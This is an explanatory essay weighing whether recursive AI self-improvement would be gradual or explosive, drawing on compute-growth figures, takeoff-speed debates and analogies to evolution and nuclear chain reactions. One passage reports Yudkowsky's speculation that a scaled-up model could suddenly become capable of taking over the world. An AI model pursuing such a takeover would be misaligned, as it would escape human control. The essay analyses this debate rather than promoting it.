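# Is Recursive Self-Improvement in AI Evolutionary or Revolutionary, and What Does the Growth of Compute Show?

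## What is the difference between evolutionary and revolutionary self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. An early form is already under way. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People disagree about how this process will affect the pace of progress. One view is that it is evolutionary, a long run of small gains, each close to what the earlier trend would predict. The other is that it is revolutionary, which can mean either a jump far above the trend or a lasting switch to a much faster rate of progress.

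### Good's argument

The classic statement is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965, the volume's copyright date), which imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

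The conclusion requires the design process to repeat, a step that Good left implicit and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each new system is better than its maker at everything, including AI research.

Repetition alone does not produce an explosion, though. Suppose the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that built it, but the total gain never passes 20 points. Good's argument also does not specify how long each generation takes, which might be a day or a decade. And because it begins with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, it does not address the years in which AI systems can do some of the research and people do the rest, which are the subject of much of the present dispute.

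### AI as a tool of research and AI as the researcher

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in both a wide and a narrow sense. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam complains that the term now stretches from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that bootstraps itself. Ord deliberately uses the wide sense, which applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether capability explodes or the gains soon fizzle out. This usage has the advantage of not assuming how the process will turn out.

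The wide sense still excludes ordinary research and development (R&D). According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an AI system that makes a product more efficient does not make the research process more efficient, and further progress then takes more and more human effort. Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, "points the research process at itself".

In the wide sense, recursive self-improvement has a weak form and a strong form. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a major input to making more and better versions of itself. It is common, and probably the historical norm. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. Strong recursion would occur if a technology planned and carried out the development of its successor on its own. No known technology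 has done this. Humans have not done it either, since each generation leaves the next more knowledge but parents do not design their children's brains.

Whether a development counts as recursive self-improvement can depend on the definition. In November 2026 METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers remained in control, with AI largely assisting them. The article defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its successor without any human intervention. METR did not observe this, but its findings do meet Ord's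 definition of recursive self-improvement in the weak form.

Recursion ranges from weak to strong. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, and suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the work that produces the next one.

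Weak recursion can produce fast progress because it compounds, and over the centuries it has been one of the strongest forces in technology. Strong recursion doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion, and Naam treats it as an open question whether even a fully autonomous loop would set off runaway progress.

### Continuity and speed

The question "Evolutionary or revolutionary?" combines two questions, whether progress is continuous and how fast it is. Progress is continuous if each step lands near where the previous trend pointed. Speed is measured by how many months or years a given amount of progress takes, and continuous progress can be very fast.

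The field's own vocabulary has blurred this. A "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts, sorted takeoffs into slow, medium and fast by the real-world time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later used "slow" for something else. His test, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports it, is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, the takeoff was slow. But doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy that grows at 3 per cent a year needs about 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. (He is also less certain than his role in the debate suggests,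 and gives the fast alternative a chance of about one in three.)

The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" takeoff really means smooth takeoff, which may well come sooner. On a smooth path, AI that speeds up research a little arrives before AI that speeds it up a lot, so the acceleration starts earlier. If the remaining research problems are equally hard in both cases, the smooth path reaches human-level AI first.

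Once the two questions come apart there are four combinations, and each has at least a rough example.

- **Continuous and slow.** The earliest guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus of the fifteenth century was easier to use and more damaging, but slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets came later, and then rifles. Seen from a distance, the improvement took centuries and followed a fairly even course.
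- **Continuous and fast.** The calculation that goes into the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, by the figures in Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*. That multiplies to about a million, along a steady trend.
- **Discontinuous and fast.** The Manhattan Project took a few years to produce an explosive with around a million times the energy density of chemical ones. A fission chain reaction needs many breakthroughs at once, and a bomb with one of them missing is mostly useless metal.
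- **Discontinuous and slow.** Over five or six million years the brains of human ancestors grew about threefold, while their capacity for symbolic thought went from almost nothing to fully general. The figures come from *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in AI capability). Against the earlier evolutionary record this looks like a leap, and it still took millions of years.

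Whether the bomb was a jump also depends on what is measured. The LessWrong essay accepts that it was a jump in energy density but argues that it was not one in effects. It cites estimates of 90,000 to 166,000 deaths at Hiroshima, and of more than 100,000 in the conventional firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945. Death tolls are a crude measure, since the Hiroshima attack required one bomb from one aircraft and the Tokyo attack required a large raid. Still, a claim that a technology jumped is incomplete without specifying which quantity jumped. Jumps are easiest to compare across technologies when expressed as years of progress at the previous rate.

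Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Because this definition is based on speed, an explosion could happen even if every improvement were small. It would still be revolutionary in the sense of a lasting change in the rate of progress.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor in each period, so the time it takes to double, called the doubling time, stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

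One equation, which Ord takes from the economics of growth, produces all three. Let $A$ stand for the capability of AI systems and $\frac{dA}{dt}$ for the rate at which it changes:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and the power $p$ determines how strongly present capability affects the pace of further progress. If $p = 0$, capability has no effect on the pace, and growth is linear. If $p = 1$, doubling capability doubles the pace, and growth is exponential. If $p$ is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the pace, and growth is hyperbolic.

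Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings happen before the end of the fourth year. The table compares this case with linear and exponential growth that start from the same level and have the same first doubling.

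| Year | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

After one year the hyperbolic case is the lowest of the three, and after two years all three are equal. Someone with only rough measurements from those two years would have trouble telling which curve they were on.

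The infinity in the last row comes from the formula, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it in reality. Growth in finite systems runs into limits and flattens into an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola may still describe part of the path better than an exponential does, and if the limit is far above the starting point, that part could cover an enormous range of capability in a short time. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, so faster-than-exponential growth does not necessarily lead to a singularity.

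Charts of growth in computing usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each centimetre represents multiplication by the same factor, say ten, rather than addition of the same amount. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so it climbs the same height every year and appears as a straight line. Linear growth appears as a curve that flattens over time, and hyperbolic growth as one that steepens.

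A straight line on a logarithmic plot can still represent dramatic growth. It means only that the yearly growth factor is constant, and the slope shows how large that factor is. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, which multiplies it by 58 every ten years. The computing power used in the largest training runs also follows a straight line, but it grows fourfold a year, which multiplies it by about a million in ten years.

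### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that AI work uses, and it serves three purposes. Training compute makes a model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, such as by trying a new training method on a small scale. Inference compute runs a finished model, whether for a customer or for the developer's own research.

Inference, experiments and training all draw on the same stock of chips, and a self-improvement loop needs all three. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. This estimate covers only inference. The AI researchers would also need compute to test their ideas and to train the successor they designed, and a training run can now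 take three months or more.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard example is AlexNet, a program that set a record for recognising images in 2012. Researchers have since matched its score with less and less compute, an improvement that Genewein and colleagues put at about threefold a year. They attribute most such gains to many small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs. More recent estimates across a range of tests are about sixfold a year.

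This is the quantity to watch if AI improves AI through software alone. A company can run a better algorithm almost at once on chips it already owns, and it can use a better AI system in its research just as quickly. Better hardware takes years because factories and data centres have to be built first.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company whose methods become three times as efficient can do what would previously have required three times the chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion over a decade. Errors in the factors also multiply, and using the sixfold estimate for algorithms instead of the threefold one would double the yearly product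 to 22.5.

Capability may not grow at the same rate as effective compute. In computer chess, according to the LessWrong essay, each doubling of computing power has added roughly the same number of rating points over a surprisingly wide range, so exponential growth in computing power produced linear growth in ratings. If frontier AI behaves the same way, a decade of explosive growth in compute could bring unremarkable growth in test scores. Genewein and colleagues consider it unsettled whether AI capabilities will follow this pattern, grow in proportion to effective compute, or fall somewhere in between.

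### The two claims

According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), both camps expect AI to speed up AI research, but they disagree about whether something will block the feedback loop before it becomes explosive.

On the evolutionary view, each further gain in AI takes a multiple of the effort that the last one took, so self-improvement will proceed in many small steps and stay close to the existing trend. On the revolutionary view, once AI systems do most of the research, each improvement enlarges the workforce that makes the next one, so progress will either jump above the trend or shift permanently to a much faster rate.

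## Why might many small self-improvements add up slowly?

The argument for the evolutionary view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each equal gain in capability takes a doubling of inputs, such as computing power or research effort. Adding a fixed amount each time is not enough.
2. Self-improvement supplies more inputs, but it does not change how many inputs a gain takes.
3. Researchers find improvements one at a time, the easy ones first, so later ones are harder to find.
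4. The loop therefore yields steady progress and no explosion.

### The doubling rule

*The Curve of Capability*, the 2010 LessWrong essay by rwallace that supplied the earlier figures on brains and bombs, proposes as a general rule that each doubling brings about the same increase in capability. In the late 1980s, rwallace added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga 500, and some twenty years later he added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet both made about the same difference to him. He attributes this to the fact that each upgrade doubled the machine's memory.

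Computer chess, with its steady gain in rating points, fits the rule. Go programs came to fit it later. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest ones relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. After programs adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a move by sampling many ways the game could continue, each doubling of compute brought a roughly constant gain.

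According to rwallace, programmers' work follows the same pattern. A program is noticeably more capable after two days' work than after one day's, and after two years' work than after one year's, but nobody would notice the difference between 365 days' work and 366. He says the same of novels, pure science and animal brains, with the evolution of human intelligence as the only exception.

Readers of the essay wanted an explanation, which is stronger than a list of examples. One suspected that rwallace had noticed a similarity between a few cases and then looked for more. He replied that he had started out believing in runaway AI and had deliberately picked fields known for fast progress. He also suggested two causes, though he had no mathematical model of either. The first is that finding a good solution is usually far harder than checking one, so the search grows exponentially with the size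 of the problem. The second is that speeding up one part of a job does little for the whole if the other parts stay the same, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Another reader compared the rule to the economists' "law" of diminishing returns, which is a rough observation supported by many examples.

### What eight times as much research buys

Suppose each doubling of a laboratory's total research adds one step of capability. If the laboratory had worked eight times as fast from the beginning, it would now have done eight times as much research. That is three doublings (2 × 2 × 2), so it would be three steps further on. If capability grew in proportion to research, it would have taken eight times as many steps.

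The speed-up is more likely to come partway through a laboratory's research. The table gives the example of a laboratory that has done 16 years of research before AI makes it eight times faster.

| Next step | Research needed, in years at the old pace | Wait at eight times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 2 years |
| Second | 32 | 4 years |
| Third | 64 | 8 years |
| Fourth | 128 | 16 years |

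The first step takes two years instead of sixteen, which would look dramatic from inside the laboratory. But each later step takes twice as long as the one before, so the fourth takes sixteen years, as long as the first would have taken. The laboratory's lead over its old path grows towards three steps but never exceeds that.

The table holds the pace of research fixed at eight times, but in a self-improvement loop each step would also speed up the research. If each step doubles the pace, that cancels the doubled work and a new step arrives every two years. Smaller speedups lengthen the waits between steps, while larger ones shorten them and make progress explosive, even though each step still takes twice as much work as the last.

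So the rule does not establish the gradualist conclusion without a further claim about feedback. A commenter on *The Curve of Capability* argued, against the programming example, that if an AI is writing its own program, the second year's worth of work takes less than a year. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of this effect as the key issue. He calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind one gets from the work existing minds put into designing it.

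### When a new algorithm beats the curve

The Go example counts against the claim that self-improvement only supplies inputs. Before tree search, extra computing power did not improve some Go programs, but afterwards it raised ratings. The new method changed how much skill programs gained from added computing power. An AI system that could discover such methods would change how much progress inputs produce, as well as supplying more inputs.

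A commenter on *The Curve of Capability* made a similar point with code-breaking. RSA-129 is a 129-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. The classic estimate, as the commenter recalled it, was that a computer doing a billion operations a second would need about $10^{15}$ years. Even if computer speed doubled every two years, it would take about 50 doublings, or a century, before one machine could finish the job in a year. RSA-129 was factored far sooner because mathematicians had found much better algorithms.

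In reply, rwallace cited Amdahl's law. Even if a new algorithm eliminates a task that took up 5 per cent of a larger job, the whole job gets only about 5 per cent faster. The commenter objected that factoring was the entire problem in this case. Another commenter, who worked in applied mathematics, said that breakthroughs in that field often solve the major part of a problem, and rwallace replied that every such problem is a small part of some bigger one.

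That may be so, but it makes the rule nearly impossible to refute, because someone can always name a bigger problem after the breakthrough. A fair test has to choose the bigger problem in advance. For recursive self-improvement, that problem is AI research as a whole, and the record partly supports both sides. The yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency are large, but according to Genewein and colleagues, few of them came from leaps like the one that broke RSA-129.

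A sufficiently general algorithm would escape the limit set by Amdahl's law. One example from rwallace is a fast method for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check, which would follow from a constructive proof that P = NP. Such a method would invalidate his argument, but he shared the consensus view that none exists.

### How large is one step?

Whether a constant gain per doubling of computing power is a poor return depends on the scale. Commenters on *The Curve of Capability* pointed out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed difference in rating corresponds to a fixed multiple of the odds of winning. One of them noted that in Go, a single grade in the amateur ranking is supposed to triple the odds. Climbing ten grades would therefore multiply a program's odds against its former self by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number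 of grades, a plot of grade against doublings is a straight line, while a plot of the odds is an exponential curve. Another commenter compared this to loudness, since a sound that carries ten times the energy seems only a bit louder.

The same difficulty affects more recent evidence for the rule. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five uses of computing: chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew linearly. He also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

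Thorstad invites anyone who distrusts these measures to name a better one that shows exponential growth. The odds of winning at chess do grow exponentially, and they come from the same games as the ratings, but it is hard to say whether they measure intelligence any better. Self-improvement, though, depends on how much faster the new system completes the next piece of research, which neither odds nor ratings measure.

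When a reader asked what "the same increase" meant, rwallace's answer considerably changed his rule. He meant that each doubling of input multiplies output by the same factor, which gives a straight line on a log-log graph. His clearest example was chip design, where repeated doublings of input had gone with repeated doublings of output. Under this rule, growth is exponential if the output is itself research capacity, and that can be very fast. He was arguing only against even faster growth, such as each doubling taking half the time of the last.

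But a straight line on such a graph is also compatible with hyperbolic growth, the case in which Ord's power $p$ is above 1. This happens if the output is fed back in and the line is steep enough that doubling the input more than doubles the output. The test that rwallace proposed for his theory is more useful than the graph. He said the theory would fail if any partly closed loop, such as using programming tools to write better programming tools, showed sustained improvement faster than exponential. He knew of no case that had. His critics replied that people still did the slowest part of the work in all those loops, and human brains had not improved from one cycle to the next. An AI that redesigned itself would remove that constraint, so the historical loops are weaker evidence about full automation than about partial automation.

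### Why ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. He cites figures from several industries. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

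Thorstad accepts that AI systems doing research would have one advantage over people, who take longer and longer to learn what earlier generations discovered, because AI systems handle large bodies of knowledge well. He thinks this would help only a little. New ideas become harder to find for every researcher, however skilled, and even a mild decline in productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

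This is the best supported part of the gradualist case, but the figures show that advances take more research effort, not that they come more slowly. Chips kept improving on schedule throughout the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already model falling research productivity. In those models, progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find. The dispute is then about which rate is larger, and figures on drugs and crops cannot settle that for AI.

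By contrast, the philosopher David Chalmers argues for a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cites Alan Turing, arguing that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important.

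Thorstad has two replies. The first is that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so the example cannot show that returns stay high through many later rounds. The second is that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The first reply is stronger, because a sceptic about an intelligence explosion can agree that returns were once high.

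Progress may also get harder near the human level in particular, because AI systems have learned a great deal from text that people wrote and may have less to learn from it once they match its authors. AI systems might get around this by producing and checking their own material, much as mathematicians learn from one another's proofs. That works best where checking is reliable, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is less clear how it would work for judgements about which research is worth doing.

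### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law gives gradualists another argument, even if ideas remain plentiful. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He expects the part that can't speed up to include physical work. Someone has to mine materials, build factories and supply electricity before better hardware exists. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, which makes further shrinking difficult no matter who or what designs them.

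While people and AI systems share the research, the human part of the work may limit its pace. The tasks AI cannot yet do are likely to need the most experienced researchers, and the junior staff it replaces cannot simply take over those tasks. Organisations also take time to rearrange their work around each new system.

These limits are real, but progress within them could still be very fast. At ten times the old pace, two years of advances would take about ten weeks, which would count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. Hardware constraints also matter less, at least for a while, to a loop that runs on software alone. A bottleneck keeps progress slow only if it covers a large share of the work and is hard to get round. A laboratory with abundant AI labour would have strong reason to look for ways round it, for instance by redesigning its experiments to need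 less compute.

### Lossy self-improvement

*Lossy self-improvement* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) applies these ideas to the way companies now build language models. Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees with the other side that AI models are becoming central to their own development and that at least a year of rapid progress lies ahead. But he argues that an explosion would also require the loop to sustain itself without people, each generation to bring bigger improvements than the last, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

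Small self-improvements may add up slowly partly because AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, do best at narrow targets. In the researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its errors on data held back from training. But a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful, and the best human researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the stage that shapes a raw model into a usable one, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, which aimed to automate the design of models, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

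This part of Lambert's argument supports the claim that self-improvement supplies inputs without changing the rule. Agents run more experiments, but judgement about which experiments matter stays scarce. This is also the part that further progress in AI is most likely to undermine, since better models could have better judgement. Lambert responds that research has too many possible directions, and too vague a goal, for models to master it as they master tasks measured by a single score.

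His other main friction resembles the doubling rule, applied to the number of agents. A researcher who starts using three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think up three or four hundred useful tasks every day. The agents are also much alike, so they tend to arrive at the same solutions, and they compete for the same computers to run their experiments. An obvious reply is to let AI systems do the managing. Lambert expects them to run into the same problem soon enough, although he gives no measurement of where the limit lies. (He mentions a further friction in company politics, because human leaders decide which projects get the money and chips, but considers it a minor one.)

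Six months later, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* that OpenAI and Anthropic use thousands of agents at once, working "fairly productively". Those numbers are for whole companies, so they do not contradict his estimate of what one person can direct. But they suggest that companies find it worthwhile to keep adding agents well after the first large gains.

METR found that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled, which is some evidence against Lambert's forecast of a nearly straight line. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) cites sceptics who reply that Anthropic withheld much of the data from the public report and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, where Lambert would expect automation to do best, so it is stronger evidence against his forecast than against his account of the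 friction.

### Which explosion the argument rules out

The force of the gradualist argument depends on how large an intelligence explosion it is used against. Thorstad argues against a very large one, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he takes from Bostrom, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. He notes that even a steady doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce the same thousandfold gain.

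Thorstad uses the growth of the human population as a warning about such curves. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to the trend and projected an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Evidence of acceleration now is therefore not evidence that it will last through a thousandfold increase. Thorstad argues that those who predict lasting acceleration carry the burden of proof and have not met it, though he does not claim that it is physically impossible.

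Someone could accept that and still expect AI to compress several years of progress into a few months before the gains slow. The claim that a shorter burst will happen needs less evidence, because the feedback has to stay strong for only a few doublings. The objections about physical limits and exhausted ideas are also much weaker against this claim, since both grow stronger as the process continues.

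The objection that applies to a short burst is that the feedback may be too weak to start one. Naam makes a similar argument, estimating from the best current data that the feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

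## Why might self-improvement produce a sudden jump?

People who expect a sudden jump think self-improvement would change the AI research process itself, whereas gradualists assume it would only add effort. Some arguments for a jump point to a leap in capability, and others only to a sharp rise in the rate of progress.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

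Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking would differ in kind from a person with better tools. People have improved their knowledge and tools, but not the brain that uses them. An AI could improve the part of itself that makes improvements, and the better version would then make the next round.

He expected such a loop either to stall or to explode. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* of his 1 December 2008 post, he thought anything resembling human-scale progress was extremely unlikely. Progress would stay steady only if each gain in ability almost exactly offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement, and there is no obvious reason for the two to balance.

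That reasoning is strongest when AI does all the work in the loop. While people still do most of the research, they keep it moving at roughly the old pace even if the AI's own contributions would soon stop, so progress on a human scale would not be a coincidence.

Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he pictured each invention leading to others, from gears to steam engines to railways, with no single moment at which industrialisation happened. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, published notes of a conversation in which he argued more generally that organisms, economies and large programs typically improve through many small changes to their details, and seldom through a new central design. Hanson thought the human brain was probably just as complex. If so, a single insight is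 unlikely to turn a weak AI into a strong one.

Hanson argued mainly against a "local" explosion, which he describes in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a small team with one AI system and tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI software, and the improved system lets the team advance quickly from there. Hanson objected that this innovation would have to be far larger and more general than innovations usually are, and that the team would have to share little with anyone else. A new idea can give a firm dramatic gains in its own industry, but it rarely applies far beyond that industry. If AI follows the usual pattern, many teams in many firms will contribute to the first human-level system, and none of them will be far ahead.

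This is a good argument against one team outrunning the rest of the world, but a weaker one against a jump by the whole field, because improvements shared by every laboratory could speed up all of them at once. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be human brains copied into software, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying.

### From chimpanzees to humans

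Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a threshold is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little visible difference, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. By analogy, developers might enlarge their models many times for modest gains, then enlarge them once more and get something that could take over the world.

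The step was also quick by evolutionary standards, taking about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander calculates that the same fraction of the history of AI research would be about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, since nothing ties the pace of evolution to the pace of AI research.

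In *The Curve of Capability*, rwallace argued that this exception to his doubling rule would not recur. Chimpanzees were far ahead of any machine of 2010 in perception, movement and social reasoning, but their abilities were extremely uneven. Even those that had learned some sign language could not parse a sentence as well as the text-adventure games on 1980s home computers. Evolution added the one missing ability, symbolic thought, when the others were already well developed. AI could repeat this only if researchers neglected a crucial area for a long time while perfecting the rest, and rwallace saw no such neglect.

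Yudkowsky objected in the comments that chimpanzees were not lopsided but complete animals suited to their environment, and that a further change happened to make them enormously more capable. He saw no support for the claim that only one such change exists, and suggested that a program's ability to modify its own code might be another. A second commenter argued that computers were lopsided because they already had immense speed and memory but lacked general intelligence, so the first one to gain it would immediately have a huge advantage.

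Christiano explains more precisely why the ability was missing. Evolution selects for survival and offspring, and for most animals a little more talent for science or technology helps with neither. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at inventing things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump suddenly when it finally sets one up, but few companies overlook something so profitable. AI developers constantly look for ways to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find easy improvements early, before a large backlog builds up.

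In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he noted that humans were not bred for general ability, and that brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be good enough to design nuclear plants. He concluded that the abilities that make up general intelligence can arrive together, and he saw no reason to expect a system with most of them to have a proportionate share of the effects.

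Other critics think the package was largely cultural. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in other species, what each animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry improvements forward. Once humans could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated across generations. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a discussion with Yudkowsky, said he had at first found the human example fairly compelling but changed his mind because AI training will not involve such a sharp cultural shift.

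Today's models start out with much of humanity's written knowledge, so they already have the benefit that human culture took thousands of years to build. They might still gain from sharing knowledge in ways people cannot, such as by copying what one system has learned into thousands of others. The human case shows that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, but it gives little guidance on how likely that is in a field where thousands of people are searching for such changes. Alexander came to think that nobody should give the human case too much weight.

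### Critical mass

Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is the multiplication factor, $k$. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows until something stops it if $k$ is above 1. Similarly, AI might contribute little until its improvements set off enough further improvements to keep the process going.

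In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky stressed how small the difference at the threshold can be. Below the threshold, one split leads on average to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

splits, including the first. A factor of 0.999 therefore gives 1,000 splits and then nothing more, while a factor of 1.001 gives growth with no built-in limit. A change of a fifth of one per cent has turned a reaction that stops into one that does not.

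The same formula gives some reason to doubt that the change would be a surprise. The total is 10 at a factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so it rises steeply well before the threshold. If AI research worked this way, developers would see human contributions set off longer and longer runs of automatic improvement before the runs became self-sustaining.

Growth just above the threshold also takes many generations. At a factor of 1.001, the number of splits per generation doubles only after about 693 generations. A bomb goes through its generations in a tiny fraction of a second, but if each AI generation took three months, 693 of them would take more than 170 years. A sudden AI takeoff would therefore need very short generations or a factor well above 1. The factor could climb that high if each improvement also raised it, but that is a further assumption about the returns to research,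 and it doesn't follow from crossing the threshold.

Alexander doubts that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction works, because he sees nothing in AI that corresponds to losing neutrons. He thinks any system that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold in some sense. He imagines Elon Musk with an editable computer for a brain, taking a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The second change might take longer, because he has used up the easiest one, or less time, because he is slightly smarter. But a system whose gains keep shrinking may never get far, so shrinking gains play the same role as lost neutrons. The threshold is the point where the system's growing ability just makes up for them.

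*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), written for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes this argument from one about the history of nuclear weapons that people sometimes confuse with it. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. That was a jump from one kind of weapon to another, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison concerns what happens inside a single pile of uranium as someone adds to it.

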